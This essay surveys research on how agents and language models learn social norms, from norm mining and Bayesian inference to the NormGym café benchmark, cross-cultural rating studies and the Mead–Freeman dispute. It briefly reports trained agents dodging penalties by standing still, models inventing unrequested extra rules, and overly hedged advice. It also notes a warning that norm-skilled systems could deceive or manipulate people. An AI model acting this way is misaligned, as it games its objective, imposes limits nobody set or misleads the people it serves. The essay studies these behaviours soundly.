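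Moving is harder to rule out because park visitors move all the time, including before nearly every sanction. The agent must either check how common each action is when nobody is scolded or rely on step 4 to remove the false candidates. Savarimuthu and colleagues sensibly put the question last, when the agent can ask something precise, such as whether littering is prohibited, and is harder to mislead with an invented list of rules. But a yes-or-no question also invites gratuitous concurrence, and the other agent may lie.

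Obligations are harder to infer than prohibitions. When a waiter shouts at a customer who left no tip, the algorithm has to identify which of the countless things the customer didn't do provoked the shouting.

Like the study of trouble cases, norm mining depends on breaches that somebody openly punishes. Savarimuthu and colleagues assume that their agents can already recognize a sanction, which they admit is difficult. An agent would probably have found no sanction to learn from when the Utku politely withdrew from Jean Briggs. The agents also drop a norm when they stop seeing sanctions for it. This is right if people have stopped caring about the norm, but if sanctions have stopped because everyone complies, an agent that drops the norm may soon break it and be punished.

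### The better route that nobody takes

Inverse constraint learning works best where mining fails, in groups that always comply. It infers a ban when capable people pass up something they would otherwise want. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start with a description of a task without any bans, a measure of what people want, such as a short walk, and a set of recorded routes. Their algorithm then repeats four steps:

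1. Work out how likely each route would be if nothing were forbidden. Good routes are more likely, but people sometimes take worse ones.
2. For each possible ban, add up the probability of all the routes it would rule out.
3. Discard any ban that a recorded route breaks.
4. Add the remaining ban that rules out the most probability, unless it would barely improve the match between predicted and recorded routes. In that case, stop.

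Let R(route) measure how good a route is. If nothing is forbidden,

P(route) = exp(R(route)) / Z

where Z is the sum of exp(R) over all possible routes. Now suppose that a ban rules out routes with a total probability of m. The remaining routes have to share all the probability, so each becomes 1/(1 − m) times as likely. If N recorded routes all respect the ban, it makes the whole set of recordings more likely by a factor of

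(1/(1 − m))^N

If half the café's customers would freely choose the left-hand door, m is 0.5, and five out of five customers using the right-hand door is 32 times as likely under a strict ban on the left-hand door as without one. If only one customer in a hundred would freely choose it, the same observation is 1.05 times as likely under a ban, so the newcomer learns almost nothing.

Scobee and Sastry found the same effect on a simulated grid. From 100 routes, their algorithm identified several true restrictions but missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. Few routes would have included that move even without the ban, because the goal lay to the right. They also recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. The algorithm inferred that there was an obstacle, but it also wrongly marked three other spots as off limits.

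That test involved an obstacle rather than a norm, and the algorithm doesn't distinguish between them. Scobee and Sastry count anything prohibited or infeasible as a constraint. One of their examples is a car that never exceeds 100 km/h because of a speed limit and never accelerates beyond a certain rate because its engine is too weak. The algorithm would likewise produce the same result whether using the left-hand door offended the regulars or the door was nailed shut. A newcomer who knew about the nails could add them to the description of the task, and the algorithm could then explain why people went in on the right without inferring a ban. But that requires knowing what people would do if no norm applied, which an outsider often doesn't know.

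The method also can't handle rule-breaking. In step 3, one delivery by the baker's driver would be enough to discard a ban on the left-hand door. The method can also infer too many bans, because a ban on everything that nobody happened to do would fit the recordings perfectly. Scobee and Sastry reduce this risk by adding one small ban at a time and stopping early. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a version of the objective that also penalizes large sets of bans.

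### The café door in numbers

Bayesian methods can combine avoidance, breaches and reactions, and they allow for people who break rules. The newcomer starts with a probability that a ban exists and updates it after each observation:

new odds = old odds × P(observation if there is a ban) / P(observation if there is no ban)

Suppose the newcomer starts with a 0.1 probability that there is a ban, which is odds of 1 to 9. If there is a ban, 10 percent of customers will still use the left-hand door, and regulars will rebuke 40 percent of those who do. If there is no ban, 50 percent will use it, and 1 percent of those will be rebuked for some other reason.

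| What the newcomer sees, in order | Chance if there is a ban | Chance if there is no ban | Odds multiplied by | Probability of a ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five customers go in on the right | 0.59 | 0.031 | 18.9 | 0.68 |
| One goes in on the left and gets a rebuke | 0.04 | 0.005 | 8 | 0.94 |
| Another goes in on the left and nobody objects | 0.06 | 0.495 | 0.12 | 0.67 |

The rebuke alone is stronger evidence of a ban than the factor of 8, which also includes the use of the door. A rebuke for using the door is 40 times as likely under a ban, but people are five times as likely to use the door if there is no ban. In the last row, the odds of a ban fall mostly because someone used the door. The absence of a rebuke multiplies them by only about 0.6.

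Now suppose the door is so awkward that only 10 percent of customers would use it even without a ban. Then 90 percent avoid it whether or not there is a ban, so the probability of a ban stays at 0.1 however many people go in on the right. A single rebuke would raise it to 0.82. A newcomer who can't tell how awkward the door is should therefore pay more attention to reactions than to avoidance.

Wrong expectations about sanctions also distort the result. The language models in Rai and colleagues' study overestimated punishment. A newcomer who made that mistake and expected regulars to rebuke 90 percent of breaches would end the same sequence at 0.43 instead of 0.67.

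The calculation also assumes that each customer chose a door independently. If the first five arrived together and four followed the first, they count as one observation, and the probability rises only to 0.17. And it considers only two explanations. If the person nobody rebuked was the baker's driver, a ban with an exemption for deliveries would fit better than either.

### Testing Bayesian norm learning

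*A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification* (Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues, 2016) applied the same kind of calculation to simulated travelers on a network of 35 points. A norm might forbid a certain point or require travelers to visit one point immediately after another. The algorithm was given each traveler's destination and the possible routes. It compared each candidate norm with the hypothesis that there were no norms, updating the odds once for the chosen route and once for any sanctions.

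As in inverse constraint learning, avoiding a point is stronger evidence of a ban when most good routes pass through it. If three of four equally good routes pass through the point, seeing a traveler take the fourth multiplies the odds of a ban by about 4. If only one does, seeing a traveler take one of the others multiplies the odds by only about 1.3.

The researchers compared their method with two that members of the team had developed earlier: norm mining and a method that assumed people mostly comply. In one test, travelers broke norms 30 percent of the time. After 20 observations, about 67 percent of the routes the Bayesian learner would take complied with the true norms, and it recognized about 85 percent of the permitted routes as permitted. Norm mining scored 5 percent and 1 percent, and the other method scored zero on both. The older methods inferred so many restrictions that they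 ruled out nearly every permitted route.

These figures probably overstate how well the Bayesian method works. Cranefield and colleagues acknowledge that they wrote the norms in their own method's notation, which may have put the other methods at a disadvantage. The simulated society also sanctioned about 98 percent of breaches, far more than the share that participants confronted in the Dutch diary study by Molho and colleagues.

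### Learning rules when nobody punishes

*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) tested whether an agent could learn norms without sanctions. In the simulation, agents eat apples that grow more slowly as a nearby river gets dirtier. Three experienced agents follow five norms. For instance, they must not take apples from another agent's territory, and a cleaner must clean the river when it is more than 30 percent dirty.

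The learner watches for 300 steps and considers 68 possible norms. It assumes that the other agents know the norms and mostly follow them, but otherwise act in their own interest. If an agent walks past an apple it could easily have eaten, the learner considers it more likely that eating that apple is banned. Researchers call this approach Bayesian rule induction because the learner infers structured rules. An obligation, for example, has a triggering condition, a result the agent must bring about and a deadline.

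By the end, the learner had accepted 83 percent of the five real norms on average, but only 32 percent of the norms it accepted were real. That share fell to 6 percent when the experienced agents followed just one norm. In some runs the learner decided that nobody was allowed to move when the river was more than 55 percent dirty. Regular cleaning kept the river from getting that dirty, so agents never had a chance to break this imaginary rule. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan call such cases "accidentally fulfilled prohibitions". The learner also accepted overlapping rules, because it judged each candidate separately and didn't account for evidence that another rule already explained.

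The learner often missed the farmer's duty to pay the cleaner in apples. The farmer had to chase the cleaner to pay, and the learner tended to treat failed attempts as evidence that no such duty existed. A human observer would probably have taken the chase as evidence that the farmer owed the cleaner something.

In another experiment, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan put three agents together without giving them any norms. Each agent tried out rules it thought might exist, and the others treated its behavior as evidence for those rules. The agents eventually agreed on several rules, many of which served no purpose. A mistaken belief about a norm can therefore come true if enough members of a group act on it.

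All these learners can find only rules that their designers gave them a way to express, much like the linguist who tested the particle "ta" only for age and familiarity. In *Identifying Norms from Observation Using MCMC Sampling*, Cranefield and Dhiman (2021) replaced a fixed list with a grammar that generates possible norms, and searched those norms by random sampling. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest using language models to judge which norms are plausible before any observation. That should help with familiar kinds of rule, but it could mislead a learner in a group whose customs are arbitrary.

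### The value of silly rules

Arbitrary customs are common. In a 2018 paper, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, McKane Andrus and Gillian Hadfield used the term "silly rules" for norms that don't directly affect anyone's welfare but that people enforce anyway, such as dress codes and greeting rituals. They argued that such rules can make a group's whole system of norms more stable.

Members depend on one another to enforce important rules, but serious breaches are rare, so they seldom find out whether others still would. A silly rule is useful because it gives them many chances to see whether others still enforce norms, and breaking it does little harm.

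Suppose somebody steals a bag at the café about once a year, and every day somebody breaks the rule about the left-hand door. Regulars rebuke 40 percent of door breaches if they still care about rules, and 1 percent if they have stopped caring. If ten breaches in a row go unrebuked, the odds that the regulars still care fall by a factor of about 150. An observer can learn this from door breaches in ten days, while learning it from thefts would take years. Raphael Köster and colleagues reported in 2022 that arbitrary norms also helped artificial agents learn to comply and to enforce.

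The argument works only if people who enforce trivial rules also enforce important ones. The Dutch diary study gives some reason to doubt this, because participants were less likely to confront people over acts they considered more wrong. For example, a café's regulars may be strict about the door even if nobody there would stop a thief.

### Hadfield's case for normative competence

Hadfield has argued that AI systems need normative competence. Wynn and colleagues, who include Hadfield, explain that systems need it because norms are extremely numerous, differ between groups, change quickly and often go unstated. Training on people's preferences uses a target that developers fix in advance, and that target can't include the customs of every workplace where a model is later used.

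According to *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an agent that learns norms from sanctions has to notice the sanctions, connect them with the behavior that caused them, and adjust both its own conduct and how it sanctions others. The most contentious part is adjusting how it sanctions others. Most of the young husbands whom Bursztyn and colleagues surveyed in Riyadh did not disapprove of wives working, but an AI system that joined in enforcing the apparent norm against it would have reinforced that norm. Wynn and colleagues also warn that systems skilled at adopting local conventions could use this skill to deceive or manipulate people. These objections are good reasons to decide separately whether to follow or enforce a norm, but they do not count against learning it.

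### A simulated café with three doors

NormGym tests whether an agent can learn arbitrary norms while it pursues its own goals. The agent spends 200 steps in a simulated café with three exits and five to nine other agents, where it has an errand such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. One of 50 hidden norms applies. One norm forbids leaving by the left-hand door, and others require agents to walk clockwise, queue in a zigzag or choose seats according to their shirt color. An agent can still carry out an action that breaks the norm, but a red cross visible to everyone then marks the agent for one step.

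The newcomer writes down its guess at the norm and revises it as it goes. It then takes its final version into new test episodes, where the shortest route always breaks the norm. Joint success means finishing the errand without any violations.

| Newcomer | Joint success | Errand completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 90.3% |
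| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 99.7% |
| Route planner that ignores norms | 0% | 100% |

Each errand has two parts, and completing one earns half credit. GPT-5.6 Sol's joint success more than doubled when the researchers told it the norm, so its main difficulty was discovering the norm, not following it. Claude Opus 5 did nearly as well in unfamiliar layouts, at 51.3 percent. The four small open models scored between 0 and 3.3 percent in the familiar café.

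People reached 88 percent when Li and colleagues counted only the best performance on each norm. Fifty participants each tried two norms from a set of 25, which gives about four attempts per norm. If attempts were independent, a success rate of 41 percent per attempt would be enough to produce a best-of-four score of 88 percent. The result shows that people can solve most of these problems, as the researchers intended, but it doesn't show that a typical person would beat Claude Opus 5.

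Li and colleagues also trained a conventional trial-and-error algorithm for a million steps on each norm. Its two versions achieved joint success in only 8.0 and 12.7 percent of episodes in the familiar café. The penalty for a violation was twice the reward for reaching a goal, and both versions often avoided violations by standing still, doing nothing but wait in about a fifth of the test episodes. When the researchers removed the penalties for violations and collisions, both versions completed nearly every errand and usually broke the norm.

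### Other people's mistakes

The stronger language models improved their descriptions of the norm quickly during the first 50 steps and made little progress after that, although they kept breaking the norm and getting penalties. Their descriptions improved most after their own violations and less after somebody else's. Watching others comply hardly helped. Most human participants said they relied either on watching others or about equally on that and their own violations.

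In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol inferred that agents had to stay more than six squares away from members of other groups. Over the next 56 steps, other agents made 173 moves that broke the supposed rule, and none received a penalty. Even if only one violation in 50 led to a penalty, the chance of 173 unpenalized violations in a row would be about 3 percent. The model dropped the rule only after it received a penalty for one of its own moves.

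The models may have learned differently from their own violations than from other agents' partly because of how the test presented them. The prompt described a model's own penalties in words, and the model's record of recent steps also included them. Another agent's penalty appeared as a red cross in an image for a single step. The presentation would not explain why the models learned so little from compliance, since their records included other agents' positions.

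In a real group, a newcomer would get less help than in NormGym, where sanctions are public, immediate and certain.

### Training on some norms and testing on others

Li and colleagues then tried to train the skill directly. They fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. They trained different versions to pick the norm from a list, choose a permitted action, judge whether another agent's move broke the norm, or do both of the last two tasks.

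The models improved considerably at the tasks they practiced. For example, their accuracy at judging other agents' moves in situations governed by the held-out norms rose from 53.4 to 79.9 percent. But the improvement carried over only weakly to the full test. The original model had no joint successes, while the version that practiced both acting and judging had them in seven of 51 episodes (13.7 percent). The other versions' rates ranged from 0 to 3.9 percent. Even after training, the models barely revised their ideas about the norm when they watched others.

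The model may have been too small. It also trained on single moments from recorded episodes, so it never had to develop and test a theory over 200 steps. A larger model trained on complete episodes might learn more.

### An irrelevant habit

In "Reading the Room", newcomers copied members' harmless quirks along with the enforced norm. Models seem to do much better on NormGym's test of this. Li and colleagues chose eight norms on which GPT-5.6 Sol had succeeded every time, and gave all the other agents an unenforced habit, such as pausing after every move. The model still succeeded every time on six of the norms and never mistook the habit for the norm. It did worse on the other two, which both banned the use of a particular door. In one of these, it took the pauses as a sign of rules about queueing and right of way, and missed the ban.

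Several differences between the two tests favor the models in NormGym. GPT-5.6 Sol is far stronger than the models that copied quirks in "Reading the Room", and the researchers tested it only on norms it had already mastered. NormGym's red cross appears as soon as an agent makes a forbidden move, whereas "No response" could be a reaction to anything in a long message. But NormGym was harder in one respect, because all the other agents shared the habit, while the quirks in "Reading the Room" belonged to individual members.

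The difference in scoring probably matters most. Wynn and colleagues counted every copied quirk as an error, whereas a newcomer in NormGym that copied the pauses would arrive a little late and still score a joint success. In some other cases, everyone's extra habit was leaving by the same door, but the task told the newcomer which door to use, so it had little chance to copy the habit.

The models' written descriptions look more like the results of "Reading the Room". Claude Opus 5 often listed four or more rules when there was only one, and 43 percent of its rules had no basis in the true norm. For one queueing norm, it described the queue correctly but invented a required exit route and areas that people had to keep clear.

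Following such extra rules can be sensible in NormGym. The score drops by 0.1 points for each step and 20 for each violation, so a detour of four extra steps is worth taking if there is more than a 2 percent chance that the direct route is forbidden. The same caution was a serious disadvantage in "Reading the Room" when messages had a word limit.

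## What language models learn about norms from text

A model could not have learned from text which of NormGym's 50 arbitrary norms applied in a given run. Most everyday customs are easier to learn from text, because people have written a great deal about how to behave at funerals, on buses and on first dates, and developers train language models on far more of this writing than anyone could read.

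### From predicting words to predicting reactions

Suppose a story in the training text begins "At the funeral, Sam burst out laughing, and his aunt". The next words are more likely to be "glared at him" than "joined in". At a birthday party, "joined in" would be more likely. A model that predicts such continuations well has learned what people object to and in which settings, without anyone having to label laughter as inappropriate at funerals.

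Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* that people's sense of what is appropriate works in much the same way. In this theory, which Leibo and colleagues first set out in 2024, people act by completing a pattern, as if answering the question "What does a person such as I do in a situation such as this?"

In one example, Alice is hungry, likes apples, and sees an apple and a banana on the table. A language model continuing the story will probably have her eat the apple. If the story adds that her friend Bob asked her to save the apple for him, the model becomes more likely to have her eat the banana. If a plate replaces the banana, the model can account for the fact that plates are inedible even if the story doesn't include it.

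The model's knowledge about plates is in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and can affect any answer. Bob's request is only in the context, the text the model is currently working from. Leibo and colleagues place implicit norms, such as how close to stand to someone, in the weights. They place newly learned explicit rules in memory, from which the rules enter the context. In people, repetition gradually turns a remembered rule into a habit, but a model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, so a rule it has just worked out remains in the context.

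The theory assumes that people have something like a language model in their brains, so the resemblance between people and language models is not a finding. The theory is more straightforward as an account of language models, but it works only for norms that leave traces in text.

### What people don't bother to write

In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), Gordon and Van Durme argued that how often people write about something does not reliably reflect how often it happens. They called this discrepancy reporting bias. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) traces it to a principle of conversation, described by the philosopher Paul Grice, that leads people to leave out what is obvious. For example, someone might mention that a banana was green, but seldom that it was yellow.

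Writers give unusual events more attention than ordinary ones. According to *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022), this makes it harder for models to tell likely events from unlikely ones. Models have less trouble with impossible events, because these hardly appear in text.

Larger models partly overcome the problem. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, asked models for the typical colors of objects and concluded that very large ones could overcome some types of reporting bias. But *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) found that, for models trained on images and captions, more data and larger size did not improve the kinds of reasoning that captions give little help with. Asking caption writers for the missing information looked promising.

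These studies are about colors, events and pictures, and the bias may interfere less with learning norms. Suppose 98 of every 100 customers enter a café by the right-hand door. Customers mention one in 1,000 of those entries online, but one in ten of the entries by the left-hand door. About two-thirds of the mentioned entries are then by the left-hand door. A model that relied on the number of mentions would wrongly conclude that most customers use that door. If most of the posts about it were complaints, though, the model could still learn that the regulars mind people entering that way.

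Text reveals a norm in this way only when somebody breaks the norm and somebody else writes about it, so text has the same gaps as a collection of trouble cases.

### Closer to the average than any participant

In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) measured how much models learn despite these gaps. They combined 37 kinds of behavior, such as laughing, reading and kissing, with 15 situations, such as a job interview or a church, to make 555 scenarios. Coincidentally, 555 people in the United States took part, each rating 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate).

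The researchers then had GPT-4.5 estimate the average American rating of each scenario. Its estimates were off by 0.68 points on average, and all 555 participants' ratings were further from the average. When the researchers rounded the model's estimates to whole numbers, like the participants' ratings, it was still closer than 553 participants. Later in 2025, the unrounded estimates from Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 were each closer to the average than the ratings of at least 98 percent of participants.

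This comparison was not quite fair, because the models estimated the average rating while people gave their own. Suppose half the participants rate kissing in a cinema 8 and the other half rate it 2. The average is 5, so every participant is three points off, even if they all know that opinion is divided. A model that answers 5 gets a perfect score, although no participant gave that rating.

Strimling and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch but argue that the comparison is still meaningful, because people rating an action's appropriateness report a shared standard as they see it, more than their own taste. That is plausible for shouting in church but less so for kissing in a cinema, where some people may know that others object and disagree with those objections.

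### When people estimate the average too

A 2026 follow-up, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms*, corrected the mismatch. This time 320 people and six models estimated how Americans had rated the same scenarios. The models still clearly beat the average person. People often gave extreme answers, as if each action were simply right or wrong, even though the task was to estimate an average.

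The models' advantage therefore does not depend on the mismatch, but it may depend on what counts as a good answer. In *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025) also gave people and models the same task, but got a different result. They used 4,407 statements of supposed common sense, such as "Eighty percent of success is showing up." Each of 2,046 people judged 50 of the statements, and each of 35 models judged all of them. For each one, they said whether they agreed and whether most other people would. A high score required both agreeing with the majority and correctly predicting what the majority thought.

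Of the 35 models, 25 scored below the median person, and the best matched or beat only about 65 percent of people. These results don't contradict the norm studies, because most of the models were much older and many of the statements were proverbs or about facts. The norm studies also used a scale, on which an estimate near the middle is seldom far from the average, while the models here answered yes-or-no questions with no middle option.

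Nguyen and colleagues also found that the models gave the same answer to both questions about 90 percent of the time. Someone using a model as an informant would want to know when the two answers should differ. In Riyadh, most men privately supported wives working outside the home but underestimated how many others did. A model that treats private and perceived opinion as the same would miss the difference.

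### Four models are not four informants

Checking one model's answer against several others, as an ethnographer checks one informant against another, helps less than one might expect because models tend to make the same mistakes. The table shows three scenarios on which GPT-4.5 was far from the average.

| Scenario | People's average | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
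| Kissing at the movies | 4.6 | 7.4 | 7.5 | 6.8 | 6.1 |
| Mumbling at the movies | 4.0 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Reading in church | 6.4 | 2.7 | 8.1 | 2.4 | 4.9 |

All four models overrated how acceptable it is to kiss at the movies. Strimling and colleagues suggest that this is because films and novels contain many romantic scenes in cinemas but rarely show annoyed people sitting nearby. All four also underrated mumbling, perhaps because the word usually sounds negative, although mumbling is the considerate way to talk during a film. These explanations are guesses, but the models clearly agreed, and anyone who treated that agreement as independent evidence would be confident in ratings that were off by about two points or more.

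Across all 555 scenarios, the correlations between two models' errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.60, with an average of about 0.49. If each estimate has an error variance of σ² and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the average of n estimates has an error variance of

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

When errors are independent, ρ is 0, and four informants reduce the variance to a quarter. With ρ at 0.49, four models reduce it only to about 62 percent, which makes them equivalent to about 1.6 independent informants. Adding more models of the same kind could never make the panel equivalent to much more than two independent informants.

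The consensus model assumes that informants answer independently, which the villagers who gave Chagnon false names did not do. Language models don't either, since they agree partly because they learned from much the same material. An ethnographer who applied the consensus model to a panel of language models would mistake shared errors for shared knowledge.

The 2026 follow-up found this pattern in practice. Errors were similar across runs of one model and across different models, so pooling the models' estimates improved accuracy only a little. People made larger errors, but these varied from person to person, so pooling their estimates helped a lot. Combining people's estimates with the models' worked best.

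Suppose a model is typically off by 0.8 points and a person by 2.4. If people's errors are independent, the average of nine people's estimates is also typically off by 0.8. Averaging that with the model's estimate reduces the error to about 0.57, provided the group's error is independent of the model's. Adding a second, equally accurate model instead would reduce the error only to about 0.69. So a newcomer who has already consulted one good model would do better to ask a few regulars than to consult another model.

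### Differences between countries

All these ratings came from the United States. *NORMAD* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2025) tested models on etiquette from 75 countries, using 2,633 short situations. In one, Michael finishes everything on his plate at a friend's dinner party to show how much he enjoyed it. Under the Egyptian norm in the dataset, he should have left a little to show that there was plenty. The models had to label the behavior in each situation as acceptable, unacceptable or neither. Sometimes they got only the country, sometimes the country and a general value such as respect for the host, and sometimes the rule itself.

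Even when given the rule, the best models answered less than 82 percent of the questions correctly, compared with over 95 percent for people. When given the country and the value instead, they fell below 60 percent. They did better on English-speaking countries and had particular trouble recognizing violations. These models are now old. GPT-5.6 Sol had a high success rate in NormGym once it had the norm, which suggests that newer models are much better at applying a stated rule.

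Language models still have difficulty identifying which rule holds where. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) compared estimates from GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies, who had rated 15 kinds of behavior in ten situations. The models estimated each society's average rating of each behavior in each situation.

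The differences between societies in the models' estimates were less than half as large as in the survey. The estimates were also poor at predicting which societies were stricter about a given action. Each model's average correlation with the survey was between 0.23 and 0.33, where 1 would mean that its estimates captured the pattern perfectly and 0 that they did not capture it at all.

This is compatible with high accuracy within one country. Suppose that people everywhere rate laughing at a party about 2 and laughing at a funeral about −2, and that countries differ by only a few tenths of a point. A model that gave the same two answers for every country would be close to right in each but would capture none of the differences between them. An outsider has already learned the norms of one society at home, and so usually needs to know how the new society's norms differ.

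The models did better on kissing and flirting than on talking or reading a newspaper. They captured differences best for behaviors that survey respondents tended to object to as vulgar. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people discuss such differences more openly in writing, which would fit reporting bias. For example, people warn travelers about kissing in public but rarely explain where reading a newspaper would be odd. The explanation is tentative because the study covered only 15 kinds of behavior.

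Asking in the local language helped only modestly. Respondents in Algeria and Saudi Arabia answered the same Arabic questionnaire differently, and no model reproduced that difference in either English or Arabic. When the question named no country, the model's answers were closest or second closest to its own estimates for the United States, but not especially close to what Americans in the survey had said.

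The survey's samples were not representative, and on average 70 percent of each society's respondents were students. But asking GPT-5 specifically about students hardly improved its estimates, so the high share of students probably doesn't explain the result.

### The norms of one online forum

Norms also vary within a country. Members of the Reddit forum r/relationship_advice vote on comments, so the top comment on a post shows what kind of advice the group approves of. *Recognition Without Authorization* (van Nuenen, 2026) compared the top comments on 11,565 posts with advice from four inexpensive, widely used models.

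In one post, a woman wrote that her husband monitored her phone and timed her trips to the grocery store. The top comment called this controlling behavior and told her to start planning her exit. GPT-4.1-nano said her frustration was understandable and suggested an open conversation and perhaps couples counseling.

This was typical. On a score for how far the wording favored leaving over staying, the top comments averaged 0.58 and the models between 0.20 and 0.40. On 153 posts where at least 70 percent of the comments favored leaving, the top comments scored 0.87 and the models 0.34 to 0.57. Some of that wider gap arises because van Nuenen chose only posts whose human commenters talked about leaving.

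Another comparison avoids this problem. All four models independently classified the situation as harmful in 891 posts. They still averaged 0.39 on those posts, compared with 0.64 for the top comments, so failing to notice the harm was not the main reason for their caution.

The models received the posts without any mention of the forum, so the comparison shows their default advice, not what they have learned about the forum's norms. In a separate test on 500 posts, van Nuenen told them to reply as a member of the forum would. The gap in recommending exit shrank by 38 percent and the gap in hedging by 48 percent, so the models had evidently learned more about the forum's style than their usual answers showed. But they became even more likely to offer sympathy instead of telling people they were free to act. Van Nuenen thinks safety training may contribute to this caution, but the study cannot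 separate it from other causes.

A model can know a group's norm and have good reason not to follow it. On this forum, votes reward blunt verdicts, members hear only one side, and advice to "leave" assumes that the person is able to. Van Nuenen treats the forum as a point of comparison, not as a standard of good advice.

### The case for thick description

Some anthropologists think better scores on such tests would not solve the main problem. *Culture in the Code* (Schmer-Galunder, 2026) draws on Geertz's thick description, which interprets what an action means to the people involved. The paper criticizes "thin alignment", in which developers infer what people value from their behavior and stated preferences.

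One of its examples is Geertz's account of cockfights in Bali. The owners of two birds staked large, equal sums even when one bird was clearly weaker. Someone who recorded only the bets would conclude that some of these men were bad at gambling. Geertz thought they were betting mainly for loyalty and reputation. Schmer-Galunder admits that one to three years of fieldwork is impractical for AI developers. She also acknowledges that anthropologists have a long record of imposing foreign categories on people, often for colonial governments.

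In *Too Much Alignment; Not Enough Culture*, Orlowski, Norhashim and Koh (2025) want models to produce "thick outputs" that reflect what formality or hierarchy means in the user's situation. They argue that a model could correctly answer 90 percent of the questions on a test about culture and still understand little about it. They propose that ethnographers study how people use models in real settings.

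The best reply to these critics is that, for everyday American norms, models can already estimate the average rating better than most Americans can. That is hard to reconcile with the view of Orlowski and colleagues that models cannot learn to fit a culture from unguided training on text alone. Goodenough's standard is whether a stranger could behave acceptably, and good predictions would be enough to meet it on most ordinary days.

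The mistakes partly support the critics, though. GPT-4.5 rated reading in church as inappropriate, perhaps because its training led it to interpret "reading" as being absorbed in a novel during the sermon. Strimling and colleagues think the American raters had hymns, prayers and scripture in mind. "Reading" covers both acts, much as "contracting an eyelid" covers both a wink and a twitch. An average over 555 scenarios hides such errors, but a person told not to read along with the congregation would notice them at once.

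Kommers, Antoniak and colleagues (2025) agree with the anthropologists in *Meaning Is Not A Metric* that numbers strip away context, but they see language models as part of the solution. Ethnographers can write thick descriptions of only a few places, and models could help produce and analyze them at scale. The paper, which Leibo co-wrote, lists difficulties such as preserving context and leaving room for conflicting interpretations. Another risk is that a model could write a rich, fluent description based on the wrong kind of interpretation.

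### Why a model can know so much and miss a new rule

None of these tests required a model to discover a norm. Gemini 2.5 Pro came closer to the average American rating than 99.5 percent of raters did. But in NormGym, where the norm is hidden, its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, completed the errand without breaking the norm in only 24 percent of episodes.

Knowing what is usual can even slow the discovery of an unusual rule. A model that knows about cafés in general has good reason to think that customers may use any unlocked street door. Suppose that only one café in 1,000 bans customers from using one of its doors. If a rebuke is 40 times as likely under a ban, as in the earlier example, one rebuke raises the model's estimate of the probability of a ban to just 4 percent, compared with 82 percent for the newcomer who started at 10 percent. This low estimate is reasonable because such bans are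 rare, and three independent rebukes would raise it to 98 percent.

Models in NormGym received many more penalties than that and still often failed to find the rule, so strong expectations cannot be the whole explanation. Leibo and colleagues' definition of a sanction points to another difficulty. They call a person sensitive to a sanction if remembering that somebody received it for action a makes the person less likely to do a in the same context c:

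P(a | c, memory of a sanction for a) < P(a | c)

A language model can easily identify what a sanction was for when the context contains a sentence such as "The owner told Sam off for using the left-hand door." Written accounts usually name the offense, because a complaint makes little sense without it. Someone who gets a cold look in the café isn't told what they did wrong. Leibo and colleagues conjecture that newcomers will adopt a group's norms by observing sanctions, but newcomers can do this only after working out what a sanction was for.

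## When outsiders got a community wrong

Some of the writing that language models learn from is wrong about the community it describes. Few readers can check an ethnography against the people in it, so an error may last for decades. In three well-known disputes, later researchers went back to the community or the original records and rejected the first account. Some questions are still open, partly because the critics' evidence had weaknesses too.

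### Margaret Mead in Samoa

In 1925 the American anthropologist Margaret Mead, then 23, went to American Samoa to study adolescence. Her best-selling book *Coming of Age in Samoa* (1928) described a society that was relaxed about premarital sex. Her evidence included data on 25 adolescent girls, more than 40 percent of whom she counted as sexually active. She also interviewed other people, including men. She made an exception for the taupou, a ceremonial virgin whom a high-ranking chief appointed and whose chastity the whole village guarded.

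Derek Freeman, an anthropologist who had done research in Western Samoa in the 1940s, attacked this account in 1983, five years after Mead's death. He argued that Samoans highly valued virginity, and suggested that people might have misled Mead. In 1987 he met Fa'apua'a Fa'amū, then 86, who had been a taupou and had traveled with Mead for ten days in March 1926. She told a film crew that she and her friend Fofoa had joked to Mead that they spent their nights with boys, and that Mead must have believed them. Freeman then claimed that Mead's whole picture of Samoan sexual life came from this hoax.

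The anthropologist Paul Shankman (2013), in *The “Fateful Hoaxing” of Margaret Mead*, compared the claim that Mead was hoaxed with Freeman's three interviews with Fa'apua'a. Freeman had published less than one page of more than 140. The interviewer in 1987 was Fofoa's son, a Samoan official who told Fa'apua'a that Mead had written insulting lies. He asked in a single question whether Mead had wanted to know what Fa'apua'a and Fofoa did at night and whether they had joked about it, so he mentioned joking before Fa'apua'a did.

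Freeman left out a later exchange in which the official asked whether Mead had questioned the women about having sex with boys. Fa'apua'a answered, "Absolutely not." In a second interview, in 1988, she also denied telling Mead that unmarried girls slept with many young men.

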